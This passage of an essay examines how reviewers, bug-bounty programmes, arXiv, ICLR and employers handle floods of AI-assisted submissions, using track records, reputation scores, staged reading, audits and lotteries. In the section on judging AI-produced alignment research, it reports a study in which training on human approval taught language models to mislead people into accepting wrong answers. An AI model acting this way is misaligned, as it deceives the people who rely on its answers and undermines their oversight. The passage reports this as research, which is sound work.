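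Payment ended on January 31, 2026, and the number of reports fell substantially, but the project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so the move may have caused some of the drop. Money also can't fully explain the flood, because Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties too, and their reports stayed flat or declined slightly. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, partly because it couldn't publish invalid reports on GitHub or label them as AI slop. Stenberg also wanted a system that could limit how often people report and set a minimum account age, which would make extra accounts less useful.

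Reports then surged again, but this time they were good. By about the middle of 2026, the team was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg said they were far better than ever before, and usually long and detailed. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve flaws, a record for the project. None of the flaws confirmed in recent years was severe, and the last one rated high dates from October 2023.

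Real flaws take more work than false alarms because the team has to write a patch, find out when the bug was introduced, and publish an advisory for each one. Suppose a false report takes two hours and a real one takes 15. A hundred reports then take 265 hours if 5% are real and 720 hours if 40% are, so the work nearly triples when the reports improve, even if their number stays the same.

Stenberg was spending almost all his time on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. A more accurate filter would not have helped much, because most of the work came from reports the project needed. Limiting reports would have left known flaws unfixed. Ending the bounty had addressed the problem of bad reports outnumbering good ones, but the project now had too few people to act on the good ones. Stenberg asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers, though he expected little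 to change.

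## Weighting entries by the entrant's record

Quotas and fees apply equally to someone with twenty years of sound work and someone who has never checked a reference. A selector can also consider the entrant's *record*, meaning how good their earlier entries turned out to be. When AI made cover letters less informative, employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to freelancers' work records.

### How much a record should count

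Suppose an entrant's past entries had an average quality of R, and the quality of their next one varies around R with variance t². A judge gives the new entry a score S, with noise variance s². The best estimate weights R and S in inverse proportion to their variances:

estimated quality = [s²/(s² + t²)] × R + [t²/(s² + t²)] × S

Suppose t² is 1. The record gets 20% of the weight if the judge is careful and s² is 0.25, and 80% if the judge is hurried and s² is 4. If noise variance doubles each time judging time halves, that increase in s² corresponds to a sixteenfold cut in judging time, such as from two hours to seven and a half minutes.

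A newcomer has no R, so the selector starts from the average newcomer, whose quality we can set at 0. The selector is less certain about newcomers because their abilities differ. If this raises the variance from 1 to 2, the weight on a newcomer's score is 2/(2 + s²). The table compares an excellent newcomer's entry, of quality 3, with a typical entry of quality 1.5 from someone whose record is also 1.5, assuming normally distributed noise.

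| | Careful judge | Hurried judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the established entrant's record | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average estimate for the newcomer's entry | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| Average estimate for the established entrant's entry | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Chance that the newcomer ranks higher | 97% | 26% |

The hurried selector makes the best use of the available information and will choose better on average than one who ignores records. But the newcomer's entry, though twice as good, still loses about three times out of four.

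The formula treats the record as exact. If the record is the average of five past scores, each as noisy as the hurried judge's score, its weight falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Hurried judging therefore leads selectors to rely more on records and also makes those records less reliable.

### Endorsement at arXiv

arXiv uses records to decide who may submit at all. Before posting a first paper in a field, an author needs an endorsement from someone who has recently published enough papers there. The author sends the endorser a six-character code, and the endorser enters it on a form. Endorsers don't have to check that the paper is correct, only that it suits the field and that its author knows the basic facts. One endorsement is enough, and arXiv can take away an endorser's right to give them.

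Until January 2026, most academics could post to arXiv without seeking an endorsement because an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Jones (2026) reports that since January 21, first-time posters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, while people who have already posted in the same section are exempt. The astronomer Ralph Wijers told her that the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, automatic endorsement requires both an institutional address and a paper that a co-author has already submitted.

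Submissions kept growing. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted 230,322 from January to August 2026, up 26.8% from the same months of 2025. Papers listed under mathematics rose by 33.5% and were 11.9% above what trends in other fields would predict. Growth might have been even faster without the new rule, but the comparison with other fields can't test this because the rule applied to them too.

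The number of mathematicians with at least five papers in the eight months rose by 81.6%, and the number with at least ten rose by 170.1%. The shares that Nee and colleagues report imply that the total number of active authors grew by only about 17%. They matched authors by name, so these counts are approximate. But much of the growth came from people who post repeatedly, and endorsement affects an author only once per field. Boboris also describes a sharp rise in monthly submissions per author, which arXiv's October cap addresses.

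### Reputation scores and vouching

Bug bounty platforms update a person's record after every report. HackerOne, which hosts curl's programme, adds 7 points when a report leads to a fix, and deducts 5 if the report doesn't apply and 10 if it is spam. The person's average score per report is called their "signal". Companies can set a minimum signal, and people who fall short get a small number of trial reports.

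If all of someone's reports are either real flaws or inapplicable, at least 5 in 12 must be real to keep the average score from going negative. At a success rate of 5%, roughly that of curl's reports in 2025, the average would be −4.4. But the reporter loses no points when a maintainer closes a report as "informative", so the score works only if maintainers are willing to mark bad reports as bad.

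Some open-source projects ask for a personal introduction instead. Vouch, a tool the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in 2026, lets a project keep a text file of the people it trusts. Newcomers introduce themselves, and a maintainer adds them to the list if satisfied. Software can then close contributions from anyone who isn't on it. Maintainers can also denounce people, and projects can use one another's lists. Vouching saves time because maintainers check each person once instead of checking every contribution from a stranger. Like endorsement, it does little about a trusted person who starts sending careless AI-generated work, unless somebody removes them.

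### ICLR's limit on newcomers

ICLR 2027 lets each author submit at most one paper whose authors have no publications at any of 25 listed conferences and journals. Anyone with such a publication can review for the conference, so the rule targets papers that add to the reviewing load without supplying a qualified reviewer. Under the ICLR guidelines, the organizers flag excess papers when authors submit abstracts. If authors don't withdraw enough by the full-paper deadline, the organizers reject papers at random until every author is within the limit.

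ICLR published unusually detailed figures to justify the rule. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors. Overall, a paper without a committee member was therefore about three eighths as likely to be accepted as a paper with one. Reviewers didn't see authors' names, so prejudice against unknown authors probably explains little of the gap among reviewed papers.

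These figures imply that if ICLR had refused all of the group's papers, it would have sent about 16% fewer papers to reviewers and excluded about 9% of the papers it accepted. The actual rule is much milder because it lets each author keep one such paper. About 40% of the group's papers, or 8% of all submissions, had authors with more than one. The organizers expected the group to be much larger in 2027. Decisions are due on December 9, 2026, so nobody yet knows how the rule will affect which papers are accepted.

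The organizers acknowledge that the rule may hurt established researchers from other fields and junior researchers resubmitting a backlog of good papers. The rule also gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell co-authorship to newcomers. The separate limit of 20 papers per author is partly meant to restrict this, but one willing reviewer could still get 20 papers past the newcomer rule.

### How people cheat on reputation

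A record is useful only if it belongs to one person who can't easily abandon it. John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, a network can't in practice stop one person from posing as many. The network could require each account to complete a task that takes effort, but someone with enough computing power can do the work of several people. AI makes fake identities harder to prevent because it can write a convincing history for each one.

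People can also abandon a name once it has a bad reputation, so a negative score on HackerOne, for example, does little harm to someone who can open a new account. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied repeated dealings between people who can change their names freely. They proved that no arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment until they have earned trust.

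Suppose a careless reporter gains the equivalent of 20 hours of work by flooding a site before losing their good name. Starting again must then take at least 20 hours of work, or they will keep doing it. Honest newcomers have to do the same work. Friedman and Resnick's alternatives are an entry fee or a certificate that gives each person a single name they can't replace. arXiv's endorsement rule also makes starting again harder, because a suspended author who opens a new account must find someone to endorse it.

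Entrants can also buy a record. A research integrity expert told Times Higher Education that paper mills, businesses that sell authorship, had offered many papers for sale before they were submitted to scientific conferences. One such paper at a listed conference would permanently exempt its buyer from ICLR's newcomer limit.

AI can also help people build a record that overstates their ability. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models applicants who can produce many papers by working deeply or by using AI without much understanding. The most able can do either, but those of medium ability need AI to produce that many. The recruiter sees how many papers each applicant has and the result of a test that people with real understanding always pass.

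Suppose 10% of applicants are able and work deeply, 30% have medium ability and use AI, and the rest produce few papers. Among applicants with many papers, only a quarter have real understanding. If the test fails 80% of those who lack it, the share among those who pass is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 62.5%

So a test can be worthwhile even for people with impressive records, especially if most of the record dates from after AI could do the work.

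### Passing trust along

A selector can't know everybody, but it may know some people who know others. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, turns such links into scores. It starts with a few known members and repeatedly passes trust along, so that a recommendation counts for more when it comes from someone with more trust. In each round,

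a person's trust = a × their starting share + (1 − a) × trust passed on by others

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and only Ann is a known member, so she has the entire starting share. She passes 60% of her trust to Ben and 40% to Cal, and both of them pass all of theirs back to her. The scores settle when another round would not change them. Ann has 0.56, because she gets 0.2 plus 0.8 of the 0.44 that Ben and Cal hold together. Ben has 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.27, and Cal has 0.18.

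Cal gains nothing by opening a hundred false accounts that all recommend him, because nobody trusts them, so they have no trust to pass on. But he can cheat by recommending one of them instead of Ann and having it recommend him in return.

| | Cal recommends Ann | Cal recommends his false account |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Ben | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Cal | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| False account | none | 0.23 |

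Cal now scores higher than Ben, but more false accounts would not raise Cal's score any further. Starting from a known member therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman worked out which rules prevent it in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). They proved that false accounts can defeat any useful rule that is based only on the pattern of recommendations and gives nobody special status. The attacker can copy the whole network using false accounts. Each real person then has a fake counterpart in the same position, so the rule must give the top-ranked person's counterpart the same score.

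Rules that measure trust from a particular known member can resist the attack. One effective rule scores each person by the single strongest chain of recommendations from Ann to them, multiplying the shares along the chain. Ben scores 0.6 and Cal 0.4, and Cal's false accounts can only create longer, weaker chains. But the rule ignores agreement, so someone whom ten trusted members each recommend moderately scores no higher than someone with one such recommendation.

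All of these rules favour people close to the known members. An excellent researcher whom nobody in the network has met gets a score of zero, the same as a fake account.

### What newcomers and unusual work lose

A small early success can grow into a large advantage when each decision depends on earlier ones. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found that applicants for Dutch early-career grants whose review scores were just above the cut-off received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those just below it. This was partly because unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterwards.

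Limiting how many papers newcomers may submit can similarly slow their progress. If each paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, someone who may submit one paper a year waits almost seven years on average for a first acceptance, while someone who may submit three a year waits less than three years. At ICLR, newcomers can shorten the wait by publishing at another listed venue or working with an established co-author. Finding such a co-author is easier for a student in a large research group than for someone working alone.

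arXiv's rule is harder on outsiders because they may not know anyone who can endorse them. An independent researcher's *Open Letter* (2026) argues that endorsement puts such people at a structural disadvantage. The researcher says arXiv refused to make an exception even after they disclosed a disability and asked for accommodation. The letter gives only one side of the exchange, but its proposal is reasonable: arXiv could hold papers from people without endorsers as provisional submissions and have its own staff or moderators review them. That would take some of the moderators' time, which endorsement is meant to save.

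Using records can also undermine anonymous review. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to more than 500 reviewers and varied whose name, if any, appeared on it. Of the reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the name of a little-known junior researcher. The reviewers may have been prejudiced, or they may have been doing roughly what the weighting formula recommends. Either way, the name changed the paper's chances even though its quality was the same.

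If reviewers see names, an editor who also considers the record will count it twice. Suppose reviewers give the record a weight of 0.8, and the editor gives it 0.8 again when combining it with their scores. The record's total weight is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, which leaves 0.04 for the paper itself. The editor can avoid this by hiding names from reviewers and adding the record afterwards. ICLR similarly hides names from reviewers, and its organizers apply the newcomer limit before review. After review, it publishes the names on every paper, including rejected ones, which gives authors a reason to protect their reputation without influencing the reviewers.

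Records are least useful for work that is unusual for the entrant. A biologist's earlier papers are a poor guide to the quality of their first paper on machine learning, so t² is larger for that paper. If t² is 4 instead of 1, the hurried judge should reduce the weight on the record from 0.8 to 0.5. A selector who uses the same weight for everyone will undervalue established people whose best work differs from their earlier work.

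### Helping people without a record

A selector can gather a little more information about newcomers before rejecting them. Ashlagi and colleagues (2026), whose work Qian and Yu summarize, model a firm that judges applicants by their experience and by application materials that AI has made less informative. The firm therefore relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have been good at the job. A relatively inexpensive test between the application and the full evaluation can restore these people's chances. The two-track hiring rule described earlier has the same aim but relies on reports that applicants can inflate.

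Suppose the excellent newcomer in the earlier example also takes a short test with a noise variance of 1. The test and the hurried judge's score have a combined noise variance of 1/(1/4 + 1) = 0.8. The newcomer's average estimate rises from 1.00 to 2.14, and the chance of outranking the established entrant rises from 26% to 80%. The same test reduces uncertainty roughly twice as much for a newcomer's entry as for an established entrant's, so a selector with limited time should test newcomers first.

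Selectors may not gather enough evidence about each entrant unless they have to. In an experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators estimated the quality of candidates from groups with different averages, and could buy extra pieces of information about each candidate for five cents each. To maximize their earnings, they should always have bought at least three. They bought fewer than three in 54% of cases, and earned less than evaluators who were required to collect the information. A firm could therefore require its recruiters to look at a minimum amount of evidence about each newcomer.

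The test can also drive people away. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on hiring junior developers, found that 75% of applicants dropped out when they had to complete a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. It cites another experiment, with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which an AI interview reduced the number who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to be deterred.

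If three quarters of excellent newcomers dropped out, only 25% × 80% = 20% of the whole group would outrank the established entrant, compared with 26% without the test. If 53% dropped out, 38% would outrank the established entrant, so the test would help. Some of the people who drop out were probably never serious about the job, but the second experiment suggests that a selector can't count on losing only those people. Making the test short, and optional for people who would rather rely on their application, reduces the risk of losing serious applicants.

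Another remedy is to reserve some places for people without records, who then compete only with one another for those places. The lower starting estimate affects them all equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. HackerOne's trial reports and ICLR's allowance of one paper similarly reserve judging time for newcomers, which guarantees that their work will be judged but not that it will be selected.

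Reserving a place for a newcomer can be worthwhile because the selector learns whether to choose them again. Suppose the best newcomer has an estimated quality of 1.2, and the established person who would otherwise get the place has 1.5. Choosing the newcomer loses 0.3 on average in the first round. If one newcomer in five turns out to be one point better than the established person, and the selector can choose them again, each later round gains 0.2 on average. After two more rounds, the total expected gain exceeds the initial loss.

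*Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, tested an algorithm on a company's past job applications. The algorithm gave a bonus to applicants about whom the company knew little, such as those with unusual backgrounds. It selected a more diverse group than the company's recruiters did, and the people it selected were more likely to get and accept a job offer. These results are estimates, because the company hadn't interviewed everyone the algorithm would have chosen. The CVs also predate modern AI. A bonus for unusual applicants is easier to exploit when anyone can generate an unusual CV, so a selector would now need to verify an applicant's background before awarding it.

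## Cheaper checks and better use of judging hours

A submitter's track record helps a selector guess how good an entry is before anyone reads it. For some kinds of entry, the selector can do much better than guess, because checking the work is far easier than doing it. Finding a security flaw may take months, for example, but running the code that exploits it takes seconds.

A quick check usually answers a narrower question than the one the selector cares about, though.

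| Entry | What passing the check shows | What people still have to judge | How to pass without meeting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The formal statement is true | Whether it is the right statement, and whether it matters | Prove an easier statement that looks similar |
| Reproducible exploit | The attack works on the test machine | Whether real users are at risk, and how badly | Attack settings that nobody uses, or assume the administrator's password |
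| Score on a hidden test set | The system does well on those questions | Whether real tasks resemble the questions | Get hold of the questions, or learn the answers from repeated scores |
| Claim that a result is important or a system is safe | No such check exists | Nearly everything | Write persuasively |

An entrant who sees a score after every submission can use those scores to raise the next one without getting better at the task. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015). Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant submits 400 sets of random answers and sees each score. The entrant reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes the most common answer to each question across the 400 sets. These answers score about 56% on the test and 50% on new questions. With 4,000 random sets, the test score would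 be about 69%. Organizers can prevent this by limiting submissions and using new questions for the final ranking.

### What computers checked in mathematics in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. It reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

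The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) lists four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to answer the first. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a journal that treated any Lean code as proof of the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the 290.

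The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check than its size suggests. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, written with the AI model Claude. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the code had compiled by late afternoon. One independent checker then accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another did so in just over three.

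The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. The communities could respond this quickly because experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which takes only a few lines in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, and because they had several proof checkers to compare. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that AI models had helped people find a spate of bugs in such checkers that year. Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs.

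Other statements take far longer to read. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Buzzard, the definitions behind the statement fill about 5,600 lines, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. At a minute a line, an expert would need about 93 hours to read them, however quickly a computer can check the proof.

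A checked theorem doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI model a short proof with a polynomial factored incorrectly and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. In OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one written estimate was stronger than the nearest result in the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the written argument is wrong, but readers who want to reuse a step from it still need to check that step.

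### What mathematicians still had to read

The Riemann proof took a day to certify, but understanding it will take much longer. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the proof last of three new AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they were.

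Many of the October papers are also hard to follow, and *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites volunteers to rewrite them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians have begun using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing a proof that others can understand. A quick mechanical check can therefore encourage people to put off explaining their work.

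DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the October release industrial pollution. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it, and that a flood of proofs uses up the attention this requires. Benjamin Friedman makes a milder point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but says his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

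"Noise" describes the unchecked papers better than the checked ones, because a journal that accepts a false theorem misleads its readers, while a correct theorem that nobody reads does little harm. But mathematicians still have to choose which of the 372 problems to study first, and a Lean certificate doesn't help them choose. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, contrasts the Riemann hypothesis, which has motivated whole subfields, with ten obscure problems that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025. OpenAI's model had only found solutions already in the literature. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to find many new uses for the October results if they come to understand the ideas.

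A new proof used to be evidence that its author understood something, much as a tailored letter used to be evidence of effort. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural. This would reward the work that is now scarce, but people would have to judge the explanations because Lean can't.

### Judging alignment research that one could not have produced

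Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If AI systems come to do most of this research, people will have to judge work they could not have produced, usually without anything like a Lean check.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. For example, an engineer who could never have designed a better battery can still measure how long it lasts. Leike makes the same claim about academic research, including alignment, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

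John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that checking a solution isn't, in general, easier than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. One reply is that a judge can refuse any program that's hard to check and ask for one that comes with a proof. This works only if good entries can come with evidence the judge can follow.

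Wentworth also gives the example of a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows indoor air out of the window and so draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and are satisfied, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the problem. Wentworth thinks that people who don't know which alignment problems matter will similarly approve research that overlooks them.

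Christiano's argument is strongest for failures that show up in use, like a battery that runs flat, while Wentworth's is strongest for those that nobody thinks to look for. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He hopes that AI systems could do enough of it to help with the conceptual questions that remain.

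Experiments on easier tasks give both sides some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after two AI models argued for opposite answers, compared with 60% without help. But *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human approval made it better at convincing people but no more accurate. People accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. In both experiments the researchers knew the right answers, which they wouldn't for a claim that a future AI system is safe.

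A case from November 2026 suggests how much AI can help a judge. Torres reports that one mathematician had spent months reading a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Within about eight hours of a colleague posting it online, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Many more people were reading it by then, so the speed may not be due entirely to AI. Also, an expert can usually confirm an error in a proof once someone points it out, but a supposed flaw in a safety argument may be as hard to judge as the argument itself.

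The new Alignment Journal has chosen to take on much of the material that is hard to judge. It judges whether a paper is correct, advances principled understanding, and is the most valuable thing for some researchers to read now. It normally turns away benchmarks, as well as tests of AI models that make no theoretical advance, though a score is often the easiest part of a paper to reproduce. Mathematicians can check the theorems it publishes, but someone still has to judge whether their assumptions hold for real AI systems. There is no direct evidence yet on how reliably anyone can make that judgment for research that AI systems produced.

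### Dividing 1,000 hours

When people have to judge, a selector can use their time where it makes the most difference. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that authors submit a 1,500-word brief with an unlimited appendix. People would decide from the brief whether the work is worthwhile, and AI models would rerun the analyses in the appendix. Kostakos offers no data, and a brief is easy to polish, but reading one takes only six minutes at 250 words a minute.

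Suppose the judges in the running example spend six minutes on each of the 2,500 entries, which takes 250 hours. A reading this short is unreliable, so assume it passes 60% of good entries and 30% of weak ones. That leaves 60 good entries and 720 weak ones, and the remaining 750 hours allow about 58 minutes for each. Assume this second reading passes 75% of good entries and 15% of weak ones. These rates fall between those used earlier for 24-minute and two-hour readings.

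| Plan | Good entries accepted | Weak entries accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes for every entry | 70 | 480 | 13% |
| Two hours for 500 random entries | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| Six minutes for all, then 58 for survivors | 45 | 108 | 29% |

The staged plan finds almost three times as many good entries as the random one, at slightly higher precision. Its advantage over the 24-minute plan comes largely from accepting fewer entries. If scores are normally distributed, judges under the 24-minute plan could raise their pass mark until only 153 entries passed, and about 38 of those would be good. The staged plan finds 45 in the same number of hours. The gain would be smaller if the same polish misled the judges in both readings.

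A good mechanical check would do far more. If it removed 90% of weak entries and 5% of good ones, it would leave 95 good entries and 240 weak ones. Judging each for two hours would take only 670 hours, and the judges would accept 76 good entries and 24 weak ones.

*Let Papers Flow* (2026) gives a formula for when it pays to let a machine do the first pass. Let h₀ be the hours an ordinary review takes, h₁ the hours for a paper that the machine passes to people, and ω the value of a reviewer's hour. Let m be the cost per paper of running the machine and of its mistakes. The staged process costs less if the share of papers that people review is below

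h₀/h₁ − m/(h₁ω)

If an ordinary review takes six hours, a harder one takes nine, and m is worth 0.9 reviewer hours, people can review up to 57% of the papers before the saving disappears. *Let Papers Flow* argues that m matters less as reviewers become scarcer. That is true of computing costs, but any part of m that comes from people correcting the machine's mistakes rises with the value of their time.

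Judges can also save time by stopping early. Suppose a full reading takes two hours, but half of the weak entries have a fatal flaw that a judge can find within 15 minutes. A judge who stops there averages 1.16 hours per entry in this pool, so 1,000 hours cover about 860 entries instead of 500. Authors then get less feedback and have more reason to polish the opening pages.

Some of the time saved should go to rereading entries near the cut-off, because a second reading helps only if it changes the decision. Suppose the selector's uncertainty about an entry's quality after the first reading has a standard deviation of one point, and the error in the second reading has the same standard deviation. For an entry exactly at the cut-off, the second reading improves the result by an average of 0.28 points. The average gain falls to 0.025 points for an entry one point from the cut-off and to 0.0005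 points for an entry two points away.

### Checking the process with random audits

A selector who uses a quick first pass should find out how many good entries it removes. In the example, 40 of the 1,720 rejected entries are good. If the judges reread 50 of the rejects for two hours each, they would spend 100 hours and pass about six, of which only one would typically be good. Slipping 20 entries of known quality into the first pass, as researchers did with cancer cases at the breast screening clinic, would take the judges only two hours. However, 20 entries give only a rough estimate, and the judges must not recognize them.

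Audits can also deter false claims. Suppose an author saves ten hours by falsely claiming to have repeated an experiment, and an audit takes three hours and catches 80% of such claims. If the selector audits one entry in 20, the penalty must be worth at least

10 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 250 hours

to the author. Auditing one in 20 of all 2,500 entries would take 375 hours. Auditing one in 20 of the 153 accepted entries would take only about 24 hours, but an author with a 10% chance of acceptance would then be ten times less likely to face an audit. The penalty would have to be worth 2,500 hours, or more than a year of work.

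In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits on Indonesian village road projects. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Audits can deter cheating, but even a guaranteed audit didn't end it. A selector with little power to punish should expect less deterrence.

### Lotteries among close entries

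If further reading would not show which of the remaining entries are better, the selector can save time by drawing lots. The Health Research Council of New Zealand does this for its Explorer Grants, after assessors have removed unsuitable proposals. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it mainly saves the judges' time.

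The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2022) describes a statistical ranking that allows for differences between reviewers and shows how uncertain each proposal's position is. The foundation can then fund the clear winners and draw lots only among proposals too close to the funding line to separate. This uses information in the scores that a lottery among all acceptable proposals would throw away.

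We don't know from either example whether the winners did better research than a panel's choices would have. When AI makes proposals easy to write, people can also raise their odds in a lottery by entering many times, which is seldom a problem in ordinary grant lotteries. If each proposal has a 10% chance, someone who sends ten slightly different ones has a 65% chance of winning at least once. An organizer who uses a lottery therefore needs to limit entries per person or set a minimum standard that takes real work to meet.

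### Interviews and work samples

In a live test, entrants show what they can do while someone watches. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues combined decades of studies on how well hiring methods predict job performance.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Average performance of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 |
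| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The last column is in standard deviations above the average applicant and assumes normal distributions. Asking everyone the same planned questions more than doubles what an employer gains from an interview. But most of these studies predate capable AI, and a work sample that applicants complete at home now partly measures the tools they use.

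Supervised tests use a lot of staff time. Spending half an hour with each of the 153 entrants accepted in the staged plan would take 77 hours. Interviewing all 2,500 would take 1,250 hours, which is more than the judges have. AI interviewers could make such tests feasible. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human or an AI interviewer, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more hires who stayed at least a month. When applicants were given a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer.

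Software developers, by contrast, often dropped out when asked to do an AI interview, so the result may not carry over to people with better alternatives. A remote applicant can also have another AI system suggest answers during the call. For papers and proofs, a live test has a more basic limit, because it examines the author's understanding rather than the quality of the work. An author may fully understand a worthless paper, and the Riemann proof would have been just as correct if nobody could explain it.
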